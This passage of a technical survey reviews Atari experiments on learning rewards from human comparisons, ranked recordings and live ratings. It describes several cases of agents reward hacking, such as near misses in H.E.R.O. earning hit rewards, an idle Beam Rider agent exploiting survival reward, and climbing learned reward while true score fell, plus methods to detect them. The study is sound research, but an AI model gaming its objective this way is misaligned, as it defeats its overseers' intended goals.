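In that game, the loss has two causes. Occasional mistakes would have made even an annotator who wanted exactly what the score rewards do worse than the oracle, and the contractors also wanted something else. The experiment does not show how much each cause contributed. In Pong and Breakout, the mistakes did little harm, so the preference for hitting the ball is the likelier cause there.

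A later experiment got better results with human feedback. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected 2,000 comparisons for each of five Atari games from paid crowd workers. They labelled and explained five examples for the workers, and discarded the work of anyone who disagreed too often with an expert on test questions. In a simulated driving task, these measures raised agreement with expert labels to 98%. The table shows average scores over three runs, with standard deviations for the two kinds of label.

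| Game | Oracle labels | Crowd labels | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 | 78.2 |
| Breakout | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 | 79.9 |
| Enduro | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 | 196.9 |
| Pong | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 | 14.5 |
| Q\*bert | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 314 | 11,013 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that crowd labels consistently did better, but the differences in Boxing, Enduro and Pong are far smaller than the spread between runs. The Breakout result is clear, however, and contradicts the 2018 result for that game.

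Cleaner labels may be part of the reason, but the training also differed. These agents learned only from recordings of another agent's play, without trying actions themselves, and the algorithm, conservative Q-learning, gives low estimates to actions missing from the recordings. They therefore had less opportunity to discover that dropping the ball is rewarded. None of the five games has a sparse score, so these experiments do not test the finding that human labels fail in Montezuma's Revenge.

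### Rewards at the wrong moment

An agent's score does not show whether its reward model is good, so Ibarz and colleagues also compared the learned reward with the true one directly. They took the finished agent and reward model from a successful run, divided the agent's play into stretches, and plotted the total learned reward for each stretch against the total true reward. If the learned reward were a rescaled copy of the true one, the points would lie on a straight line.

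With the oracle's labels, the rewards agreed reasonably well in most games over stretches of 25 steps, and better over 1,000 steps, a little more than a minute of play. With human labels, they did not agree in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the three games where the agents had done badly. Both kinds of label gave good agreement in Enduro. In H.E.R.O. and Q\*bert, human labels gave good agreement only over the longer stretches.

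Longer stretches hide timing errors. Suppose a reward model rewards the right event ten steps early. If the event falls at a random point, the reward lands in the wrong 25-step stretch 40% of the time, but in the wrong 1,000-step stretch, which lasts about a minute, only 1% of the time.

An agent can exploit those ten steps. The list *Specification Gaming Examples*, which collects cases of programs meeting the letter of an objective and missing its point, describes what happened in three games:

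- In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward came too early, for a movement that seemed to lead to the key. The agent made the movement and did not take the key.
- In H.E.R.O., shots that barely missed a spider earned the reward for hitting it.
- In Private Eye, the reward came for actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect, without any capture.

The key adds to the true score only once, when the explorer takes it. A near miss leaves the key in place, so the agent can collect the early reward repeatedly.

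The way a reward model learns makes such errors likely. A label covers the whole clip, and a clip that ends with the key also contains the jump towards it. The model can learn to reward the key rather than the jump only if other clips show the jump without the key. An expert's recordings will hardly ever show that, because an expert who jumps for the key gets it. Where points are frequent, the agent's own clips include many near misses from the start. In Breakout, for instance, some clips end while the ball is still flying towards the bricks.

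### Freezing the reward model

In ordinary training, the reward model keeps changing along with the agent. To find out what it had learned by the end, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped its training, and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

Although the new agent got a finished reward from the first step, it did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained alongside their reward models. It did much worse in H.E.R.O., Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The training curves, from one run per game, show the reward according to the model climbing steeply while the true score fell, because the new agents had found the near misses that the model rewarded.

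The original agents had trained on the same kind of reward without getting stuck in this way, and the researchers credit the labels that kept arriving during training. Once an exploit takes up a noticeable part of the agent's play, it appears in the clips being labeled. In a game with rare points, the correction will usually come from a tie. Suppose the reward model gives a clip of near misses a total of 3 and a clip of idle walking a total of 0, and so predicts a 95% chance that the annotator will prefer the near misses. Neither clip contains points, so the oracle labels them a tie, and training on that label pulls the two totals together. Ties are therefore good for correcting rewards the model has wrongly assigned, though they provide little information about where the points are.

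Correcting an exploit does not take many comparisons. Under the full schedule, the oracle compared about 50 pairs of clips per round at the start of training and about 5 at the end. If an exploit filled a fifth of the agent's play, 36% of random pairs would include it, or one or two pairs in each of the last rounds. Human annotators responded more slowly because they labelled clips only every six hours, or about every twelve rounds.

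In some runs, mostly those with errors in the labels, the true score dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, and then recovered. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and concluded that continuing feedback is effective against reward hacking in Atari games.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that reprints one of these training curves, is more cautious. It says that whether such exploits can be overcome in practice is arguably one of the largest open questions and "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". Correcting an exploit afterwards is acceptable in a game that restarts, but the agent has to misbehave before anyone can mark the behaviour down.

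Seaquest shows a different limit, one that more of the same labels would not have overcome. The agent never learned to surface for air in any set-up, even though the recordings came from a player who scored 74,374 points and must have surfaced many times. The extra time to shoot outweighed the oracle's small penalty for the end of a game, and the oracle's comparisons did not convey how much more the agent would have earned by surfacing with rescued divers. Even a reward model that matched the oracle perfectly would have taught the agent to stay underwater and keep shooting.

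### Later work on frozen rewards

The test with frozen models took up half a page of the 2018 paper. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) built a study around it in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They argue that good play by an agent trained alongside its reward model is weak evidence that the model has captured the goal. Someone who needs only that agent can discard the reward model, but training a better or different agent later requires a reward that works from the start of training.

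They worked with simpler tasks than Atari and with labels generated from the true reward. In the first task, a simulated two-legged creature learns to run. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. The original agent ran better with 8 million total training steps than with 1 million, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model did worse.

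The labelled clips suggest an explanation. The agent with more training was soon running well, so nearly all of its clips showed good running. The reward model therefore learned little about how to get from stumbling to running, and a new agent starts out stumbling. The same may have happened in the hard Atari games, where recordings kept the labelled play close to an expert's, though McKinney and colleagues caution that the failures in complex tasks may have other causes.

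The second task has two rooms joined by a small doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the labels contained little information about it, and a single reward network sometimes gave a place there a higher value than anywhere in the inner room. Some new agents trained on that network went to such places and earned almost no reward. Averaging five networks eliminated these failures because the networks made their mistakes in different places. The original agents did equally well with one network or five, so their performance alone would not have shown the difference.

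The 2018 experiment used one reward network, whereas Christiano and colleagues had averaged three. The single network may have left more false rewards for a new agent to find, but no Atari experiment has tested this.

Frozen reward models also hurt performance in games with frequent points, which the 2018 results alone would not suggest. Michaud and colleagues trained reward models on an expert agent's play, using the exact true reward at every step, a far richer signal than comparisons. In Breakout, a new agent trained on the frozen model scored 142 points, compared with 360 for an agent trained on the true reward. With the score display removed, the scores were 90 and 259. In Seaquest, with the display visible, the new agent scored less than half as much as an agent trained on the true reward. The reward models' training data included no beginner's play, which fits the explanation from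 the running task.

The same researchers use a toy example to show how a reward model can be right on all its training data and still have learned the wrong rule. An agent moves about a grid and earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal square, which hides the goal from view. The reward model learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. This rule was correct throughout the original task, but an agent that found a way to delete the goal would have been rewarded without reaching it.

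Retraining sometimes works. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a flawed hand-written reward and corrects it with comparisons. New agents trained on the corrected rewards performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and blood-sugar control. In the blood-sugar simulation, performance fell when the new agents trained for much longer than the original ones had. A corrected reward may therefore be safe only for about as much training as went into correcting it.

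Another approach is to look for exploits before relying on an agent. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, replaced the single reward model with a large sample of reward functions, all of them plausible given the preferences. They first trained a network to summarise each Atari screen as a short list of numbers $\phi(s)$ and then held it fixed, so that a reward function was just a set of weights:

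$$R(s) = w^{\top}\phi(s)$$

Trying new weights takes little computation, and a laptop produced 100,000 samples in five minutes. Each sample gives a trained agent a different total, and the spread of totals yields a lower bound that the agent's true performance should exceed with, say, 95% probability. An agent that has learned the game should do well under nearly all of the plausible reward functions, while one that exploits a quirk may do very well under some and badly under others. A high average with a low bound is therefore a warning sign. Brown and colleagues present evidence that such bounds help to detect reward hacking in Atari games. The method works only if some of the sampled reward functions disagree about the exploit. If they all reward a near miss as if it were a hit, the bound will be high too, and someone will still have to watch the agent play to notice the problem.

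## Learning from ranked recordings of whole games

An annotator who compares short clips has to keep working for as long as the agent trains. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) needs only a ranking of a dozen recorded games, made before training starts. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced it as a way to train agents that play better than the recordings. In practice, rankings have worked mainly in games where an agent scores easily, although they look well suited to sparse scores because two whole games seldom have the same score, even when most short clips contain no points.

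### Inverse reinforcement learning on Atari

T-REX is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded behaviour. Most such methods look for a reward under which the recorded play appears nearly optimal, and training on that reward gives an agent little incentive to play any better.

Before T-REX, these methods had also done badly on Atari. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, tried an adversarial version that had worked on simulated robots. It trains the agent's policy $\pi$ against a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an action came from the expert and not from the agent:

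$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the learned reward for action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent trains on $f$, the discriminator retrains on the agent's new play, and the cycle repeats. With eight expert recordings, the basic version scored zero in Enduro, the same as random play. The discriminator had partly memorised the recordings and misclassified new games by the same expert. When Tucker and colleagues trained the discriminator on more of the agent's play, the agent learned to accelerate and steer but still ran into other cars. Its score stayed far below the expert's score of more than 400.

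A later adversarial method, VAIL, did little better with very short recordings. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained it on a tenth of an expert's play up to the first lost life, and it fell short of the expert in five of six Atari games. When they added rewards for novelty, the agent beat the expert in all six. But they caution that this partly reflects games where seeking novelty earns points, so the agent had not necessarily learned what the expert was trying to do.

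### How T-REX works

Brown, Goo and colleagues looked instead for a reward that explains why some games are better than others. Their Atari experiments went through five steps:

1. They trained an agent with PPO on the true score, saved copies of it at intervals, and recorded 12 full games by copies of differing skill.
2. They ranked the 12 games by true score.
3. They repeatedly picked two games and cut a stretch of equal length from each, 50 to 100 observations long. At one observation per agent step, that is about three to seven seconds. Each stretch inherited its game's rank, so the one from the better game counted as better. This produced 6,000 pairs.
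4. They trained a reward model on these pairs, using the same formula and loss as for clip comparisons.
5. They froze the reward model and trained a new PPO agent on it for 50 million frames, with no further feedback.

The reward model's only input is the screen, so it does not need a record of which buttons the player pressed. The researchers blacked out the score, the number of lives, and other revealing displays, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest.

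Step 3 also requires the stretch from the better game to start no earlier in its game than the other stretch does in its own. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than cutting stretches at random. They suggest this is because the rule avoids comparing the opening of a good game with a late part of a bad one, and because it favours a reward that rises as the game progresses.

The rule also assumes that later play is better. If two games are equally long and the starting points are otherwise random, the worse stretch starts halfway through on average and the better one three quarters of the way through. A reward model that could infer the time from the screen would match nearly every label without learning anything about good play. In Breakout, the missing bricks show how much time has passed, which does no harm because every missing brick also earned points. In other games, the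 passage of time may have little to do with the score. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) adds that the rule keeps the learned reward from falling below its starting level, which is wrong for games in which a player's position can get worse.

### One judgement for thousands of frames

Suppose points arrive at random, once a minute on average, and a game lasts five minutes. Two games then have the same number of points only about 13% of the time, whereas 95% of pairs of 1.7-second clips contain no points. Rare points are therefore still enough to rank whole games, as long as the recorded players score at all.

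The ranking contains little information. Twelve games can be put in $12!$ different orders, so a ranking carries at most $\log_2 12! \approx 29$ bits. That is as much information as 18 clip comparisons provide in a game with points every two seconds, or about 80 in a game with points every minute. T-REX gets thousands of labels from the ranking by reusing each judgement. Twelve games form 66 pairs, and each pair supplies about 90 pairs of stretches of play.

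Many stretches inherit labels that do not fit them. The table shows roughly how many, assuming that each stretch lasts five seconds, points come at random moments, and the better player scores twice as often as the worse one.

| Better player scores | Label agrees with the points | Equal points | Label contradicts the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| every 4 seconds | 52% | 30% | 19% |
| every 60 seconds | 8% | 89% | 4% |

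When a game awards points often, labels that agree with the score outnumber those that contradict it by almost three to one, and a network can average out the errors. When points are rare, about nine in ten labels rank one clip above another that earned the same number of points. An oracle comparing these clips would call them ties, but T-REX trains the reward model to prefer whatever else distinguishes a good player's game. That could be useful, such as progress toward a key, or irrelevant, such as a change in the scenery.

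Spreading a judgement over many steps causes problems in other tasks too. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that a network trained on preferences between long segments gives unreliable rewards for single steps, which makes it hard for the agent to learn which actions mattered. Their method for simulated robots updates the agent from whole segments instead.

### Results in eight games

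T-REX scored higher than the best of its 12 recordings in seven of eight games. Its scores are the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate its typical performance. The imitation column shows the scores of an agent that copied the same recordings. For the last two columns, crowd workers watched pairs of recordings and chose the better one in each, and the researchers trained on the majority answers.

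| Game | Best recording | Imitation | T-REX, ranked by score | T-REX, ranked by people | Accuracy of people's rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| H.E.R.O. | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
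| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

The largest score, in Q\*bert, is the least convincing. The agent found a repeatable trick that none of the recordings contained, luring an enemy called Coily into jumping off the pyramid. The learned reward tracked the true score poorly in this game, so the agent's points do not show that the reward model had captured the game's aim. In Pong, the reward model learned to give higher rewards to long games that neither side clearly wins, much like the endless rallies in the 2017 experiment.

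In Enduro, a reward model trained on short stretches produced an agent that scored zero. The researchers switched to 2,000 pairs of full games, keeping only every third to sixth frame, and the agent scored 587. They do not explain the difference, but the rule about starting times may be responsible. Enduro's scenery changes as the race goes on, however well the agent drives, so a network could predict the labels for short stretches from the scenery alone. Two full races pass through the same scenery, so they differ mainly in the driving. In a later experiment, the highest-rated Enduro scene showed the lighting changing between two sections of the track, which lends some support to this explanation. But that experiment also used short stretches, and its agent still learned to pass cars, so the scenery cannot be the whole explanation.

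H.E.R.O. was the outright failure. Brown and colleagues blame the game's complexity and a learned reward that did not carry over to better play. Imitating the same recordings earned 2,167 points, so they contained usable play. The reward model had also learned something sensible, since the scene it rated lowest shows a bomb killing the player instead of breaking the wall. A reward that penalised all explosions would discourage the agent from blasting walls, though nobody tested whether this happened. Crowley and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that stretches from different parts of a long task are hard to compare. For example, ranking a few seconds of flying down a shaft against a few seconds of clearing a wall makes little sense.

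H.E.R.O. awards points often, so rare points cannot explain this failure. Ibarz and colleagues' agent also scored well in the game, using far better recordings and continuing feedback.

### Wrong rankings, time order and human players

The crowd rankings partly address the objection that T-REX relied on the true score. With them, the agent still beat the best recording in five games, even though people often disagreed with the score. In Beam Rider, people ranked more than a third of the pairs incorrectly, but the agent did as well as it had with rankings from the true score. In Enduro, however, the crowd's answers were right only 59% of the time, little better than guessing, and the agent scored almost nothing.

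A more controlled test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers randomly swapped neighbouring recordings in the ranking and found that T-REX still worked when about 15% of pairs were in the wrong order.

They also tried replacing the ranking with time order, which needs no judge but assumes that an agent's later games are better than its earlier ones. In one test, the best recorded Hopper travelled 3.7 units, the agent trained on the true ranking 15.1, and the agent trained on time order 10.7. In one of two tests with a four-legged robot, the agents trained on time order and on the true ranking both did much worse than the best recording. This comparison covered only robots, so it isn't direct evidence about Atari.

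The only test on a game with a sparse score used recordings of novice human players. For each of five games, the researchers discarded recordings with duplicate scores, chose 12 of the rest, and ranked them by true score.

| Game | Best human recording | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,360 | 551 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
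| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored nothing even though the ranking was correct, had no ties, and included games with thousands of points. Brown and colleagues compare the game to H.E.R.O., which also combines a maze with several objectives. Exploration is another likely obstacle. T-REX does not train the new agent to imitate the players, so the agent starts with random play and has to reach the key using only the learned reward. The experiment does not show whether the reward model gave poor guidance or the agent never reached the places where its guidance was good.

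### D-REX: rankings made with noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need to start with ranked recordings. Their method, D-REX, trains a network to copy ten unranked recordings, then makes the copy play worse by choosing some of its actions at random. The copy plays 20 games at each of five noise levels, with 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions random. D-REX ranks games with less noise above those with more and passes the ranked games to T-REX.

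If the copy would choose the best action with probability $\beta$, and a share $\epsilon$ of its actions is random, then in a game with many possible actions the share of wrong ones is about

$$1-\beta(1-\epsilon)$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, the percentages of wrong actions at the five noise levels are 22%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Brown and colleagues confirmed that the copy's score fell almost steadily as noise increased in the seven Atari games used in the 2017 experiment.

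The assumption that performance falls steadily with noise is doubtful for a game like Montezuma's Revenge. A copy that takes a quarter of its actions at random might never reach the key, and four of the five noise levels would then earn zero. D-REX would still rank them, but the ranking would no longer reflect the score. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a paper on learning from players of mixed skill, notes that the assumption may not hold in more complex tasks generally.

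D-REX beat its best recording in every game except Pong, but some of this success may come from simply rewarding the agent for surviving. Both methods squeeze the reward model's output into the range from 0 to 1 before the agent receives it, so the agent gets some reward for every step it survives. To find out how much this matters, the D-REX researchers trained an agent that received a reward of exactly 1 at every step.

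| Game | Best recording | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

Agents rewarded only for surviving outscored the best recording in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. In Beam Rider they also beat T-REX's score of 3,336. Outscoring the recordings in these games is therefore weak evidence of a good reward model. Enduro provides much better evidence, because an agent there can prolong the game by doing nothing, which earns no points, yet both T-REX and D-REX learned to overtake. Seaquest also allows long idle games, but the margins over the best recording were small.

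The D-REX agent sometimes exploited the survival reward by sitting at the start screen and collecting small rewards. The researchers stopped this by adding four recordings of an idle agent and ranking them last.

### Bayesian REX and the idle agent

Bayesian REX, Brown and colleagues' method for sampling many plausible reward functions, used the same recordings as T-REX and outscored the best of them in all five games tested. In Breakout it scored 391, compared with T-REX's 221. In Enduro, an agent trained on the average of the sampled rewards scored 488, while one trained on the single most probable reward scored 135. Evidently, quite different rewards can fit the same rankings, and a method that picks only one can pick a poor one.

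An idle agent exposed the same weakness as in D-REX. In Beam Rider it did nothing for 99,994 steps and scored zero, but its average predicted total reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a partly trained agent that scored 2,587. The problem was visible in the spread of predictions, where the 95% lower bound was −1,557 for the idle agent and 31.5 for the other.

The same warning sign was misleading in Breakout. The agent with the lowest bound, −370, was a good one that scored 401, while an idle agent that never released the ball had a bound of 1.0. The recordings had reached only 32 points, so none showed the ball hitting the upper bricks, and some of the sampled rewards penalised such hits. The researchers then added one recording of each agent, ranked the good one first and the idle one last, and ran the method again. The good agent's bound rose to 289 and the idle agent's fell to −13.5.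 Two well-chosen recordings corrected an error that could not have been found from the original ranking, but someone first had to watch the agents play.

### Dense games and recent methods

The choice of games limits what these results show about sparse scores. D-REX used the seven games of the 2017 experiment, T-REX added H.E.R.O., and Bayesian REX used five of the seven. None of these eight games has a sparse score in the 2016 classification. T-REX beat the best recording in all six that are classified as easy to explore. Among games classified as hard to explore, it succeeded in Q\*bert through a trick and failed in H.E.R.O., Ms. Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge. All of these hard games except Montezuma's Revenge have dense scores, so difficulty of exploration predicts T-REX's failures better than how rare points are.

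The recordings also depend on the score, even when crowds rank them, because the agent that produced them was trained on it. In Enduro, the PPO agent earned nothing for its first 3,000 training updates, and the researchers took their recordings from later updates. An agent that never scored would supply 12 games tied at zero. Without a score to train on, someone working with a sparse game would need recordings of human players, as in the failed test on Montezuma's Revenge.

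In later work, *TROFI* (2025) keeps T-REX's ranked recordings and random stretches but uses the learned reward to label a fixed collection of play, then trains an agent on the labeled play. Crowley and colleagues compare whole recordings thinned to one step in 40, so that each comparison covers a complete attempt, and discard pairs whose noise ranking contradicts the score. In a simulated game of capture the flag, their learned reward followed captures by both sides more closely than D-REX's did. But copies of human players played the matches, and the researchers left training an agent on the learned reward to future work.

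Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, build rankings from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". A person comparing two failed attempts can only call them equal, but a rating also records that both were poor. The method takes one recording from each rating class, ranks them by predicted total reward, and penalises the squared difference between predicted rank and rating. Early in training, when nearly everything the agent does is bad, the method divides the low ratings more finely so that a slightly better attempt can still get a higher rating. This could help when an agent has not yet scored, but they tested the method on simulated robots, not on Atari.

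## Live human ratings in Bowling and Skiing

Live ratings apply to much shorter stretches of play than T-REX's rankings of whole games. A person watches the agent play and presses a key for good or bad, usually within a few seconds of the action being rated. The agent learns to predict these ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. On Atari, researchers have tried this in Bowling, and in Skiing with ratings of recorded play. Both games award points well after the actions that decide them.

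### Scores that arrive late

In Bowling, the player moves the bowler up or down, releases the ball and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. Points come only at the end of a turn, which lasts more than 200 frames according to *RUDDER* (2018). If the first ball knocks down every pin, the turn is a strike, and its points arrive at the end of the next turn, together with the points earned in that turn, according to *FRESH* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2020). An agent that bowls a strike and then a poor turn can easily credit the strike's points to the poor turn.

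Skiing has a longer delay, since the penalty for missed gates comes only at the finish. According to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021), each missed gate adds five seconds to that penalty, and the agent also loses a little reward at every step for the time elapsed. A near-perfect run takes about 500 agent steps, so the usual discounting reduces the penalty for an early miss to almost nothing. Discounting can even favor a slower run, because finishing later postpones the penalty. Reward clipping removes what is left of the signal, since the final penalty becomes −1 whether the skier missed one gate or all of them.

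The 2016 classification lists both games as easy to explore, but standard agents played them badly. In Bowling, several deep reinforcement learning agents scored between 35 and 70 points out of a possible 270 after days of training. In Skiing, plain DQN did worse than random play.

### How Deep TAMER uses a rating

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended a 2009 method by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which had worked only in tasks with short descriptions of each situation. The new version learns from pixels:

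1. Before anyone rates anything, a network learns to compress two successive screens from random play into 100 numbers. It then stays fixed, so the ratings have to train only a small network on top of it.
2. The agent plays at about 20 steps a second. For each of the four possible actions $a$ in situation $s$, the small network predicts a rating $\hat H(s,a)$, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction.
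3. When the trainer gives a rating $h$, the program attaches it to every step that took place between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier.
4. The network trains on the new rating at once. Every 10 steps it also trains on a sample of all the ratings so far.

The loss for each pair of a step and a rating is

$$w\,\big[\hat H(s,a)-h\big]^2$$

where $w$ is the probability that the trainer meant the rating for that step. The researchers treated all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely, so about 76 steps share each rating equally.

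Most of those steps had nothing to do with the result. If a trainer praises a strike, the praise also goes to many steps on which the ball was already rolling and the joystick no longer mattered. This should do little harm, because the agent only compares actions within one situation. Once the ball has curved, all four actions lead to the same result and should get the same ratings on average. Before the throw, ratings depend on the action, since a good release gets praise and a bad one criticism.

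The window has to include the throw. Warnell and colleagues also tried a distribution from the original TAMER work that gives delays of more than two seconds a probability of only about 0.6%. Agents trained this way did worse. The trainers tended to wait until they saw the pins fall, typically two to four seconds after the throw or the curve.

Deep TAMER does not add up future ratings the way ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards. A trainer who praises a throw has already considered its consequences, so the rating works like the estimate $Q(s,a)$ in DQN. The delay before the points arrive doesn't matter because the agent never receives them. The agent also has no incentive to return to a spot where a trainer once praised it. That incentive caused the reward pits in the 2018 experiment.

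### Fifteen minutes of training

Nine people each trained a Bowling agent. They first played two games themselves and practised rating for 10 minutes, then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes, typically giving about 1,000 ratings. On average, the agents passed their trainers' own scores after seven minutes. By the end, the agents had also passed an expert game tester, who averaged about 150 points. Xiao and colleagues report that Deep TAMER averaged about 180 points, with a best score of about 200.

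Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did, though the trainers had practiced for only two games. The agents also outscored DQfD, which is a harder comparison because DQfD had learned from recordings of expert play. Warnell and colleagues conclude that ratings have an advantage over demonstrations when a task is hard to perform but easy to judge.

The original TAMER, which predicts ratings with a weighted sum, learned nothing useful from the same screens with the same amount of training, so the deep network was essential. Bowling also suits the method unusually well, because the player faces nearly the same decision every turn and a trainer can correct the same throw repeatedly.

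### FRESH: ratings added to the score

FRESH (Feedback-based Reward Shaping) keeps the game's score and adds the ratings to it. The person doesn't rate live play but watches recordings, slowed down if necessary, and marks actions and situations as good or bad. "Cannot tell" is also an allowed answer. A network learns from these marks, and the agent trains on

$$r = r_{\text{game}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{action}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{situation}}$$

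The action bonus is 1 when the agent takes the action the network predicts is best, and the situation bonus is 1 when the agent reaches a situation the network classifies as good. Otherwise, each bonus is 0. The network has ten output branches for each kind of mark, trained on different samples, and the agent gets no bonus when the branches' outputs differ too much. With a single branch, the Bowling agent scored below the human expert.

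The researchers collected 500 ratings for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing from random play, then asked for more after every 30 games. Over five runs, the Bowling agent averaged 187 points, little more than Deep TAMER achieved in 15 minutes without using the score. Rating only actions worked almost as well as rating both actions and situations, but rating only situations was not enough.

FRESH clips the rewards in Skiing, so the agent could have learned very little about the gates from the score, and the human ratings must have taught it to pass through them. The table compares its score with those of agents trained without human ratings. The figures for random play, the human player and the best possible run come from *Agent57* (2020), and those for the other agents come from *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*.

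| Player | Skiing score |
|---|---|
| DQN | −29,751 |
| Random play | −17,098 |
| Rainbow (DQN with several improvements) | −12,958 |
| FRESH | −4,400 |
| Human player | −4,337 |
| Agent57 | −4,203 |
| C-DQN | −3,697 |
| Best possible | −3,272 |

The scores appear to be in hundredths of a second, since 500 agent steps last 33 seconds. DQN's result would then correspond to a run of about five minutes, which suggests that it had learned to go slowly.

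Agents can also solve Skiing without human ratings. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to beat the human score, but *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) describes an agent that solved the game in under 1.5 billion steps by learning which earlier moments predict a later reward. C-DQN, a version of DQN with a more stable training loss, used less than 0.1% of Agent57's computation. Its designers chose a discount factor of about 0.9998 with Skiing in mind, so that a penalty 500 steps away still counts for about 90% of its value. As in Enduro, people helped most where the learning algorithm was badly suited to the game.

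Adding ratings to the reward also brings back the risk of reward pits. To counter this, Xiao and colleagues penalized the agent whenever the screen barely changed. A hand-written reward caused the same problem in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The reward was meant to guide the skier between the flags, but the agent learned to stop there, so the researchers added a reward for speed.

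### Ratings that change with the player

Deep TAMER assumes that each action in each situation has one correct rating. James MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable detour, and the workers rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 after bad behaviour, when the step was an improvement, but −18.3 after passable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

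A network that fits a fixed number to each action can unlearn good behaviour when later rewards for it are smaller. The researchers demonstrated this on a wheeled robot trained with TAMER. They taught it to stay still near a ball, using many rewards in quick succession, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. This single reward was smaller than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the predicted rating for staying below the one for driving, and the robot drove forward.

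Their remedy is to treat a rating as an advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose three actions are worth 1, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 4 and deserves praise, but its advantage drops to about −5 once the agent nearly always takes the best action. The best action's advantage falls towards zero as the agent learns to take it, which fits the observation that trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

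Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no reward model. It multiplies each rating $f$ by the direction of change that would make the rated action more likely:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and $\alpha$ for the size of the change. Even faint praise makes the action more likely, so the robot's mistake cannot occur. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction between Deep TAMER, which replaces the task's reward, and COACH, which guides the policy directly.

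If ratings equal advantages, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a version in which each rating also affects earlier actions. The proof works because the advantages of an agent's own future actions average to zero, so later ratings do not bias the credit given to earlier actions.

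The dog experiment only partly supports the idea. If a dog always takes the passable route, taking it again has an advantage of zero, yet the workers rated it −18.3. They seem to have judged the dog partly against the behaviour they wanted. The tests of COACH have also been outside Atari. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended it to deep networks, but tested it in Minecraft.

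### Recent experiments with 50 raters

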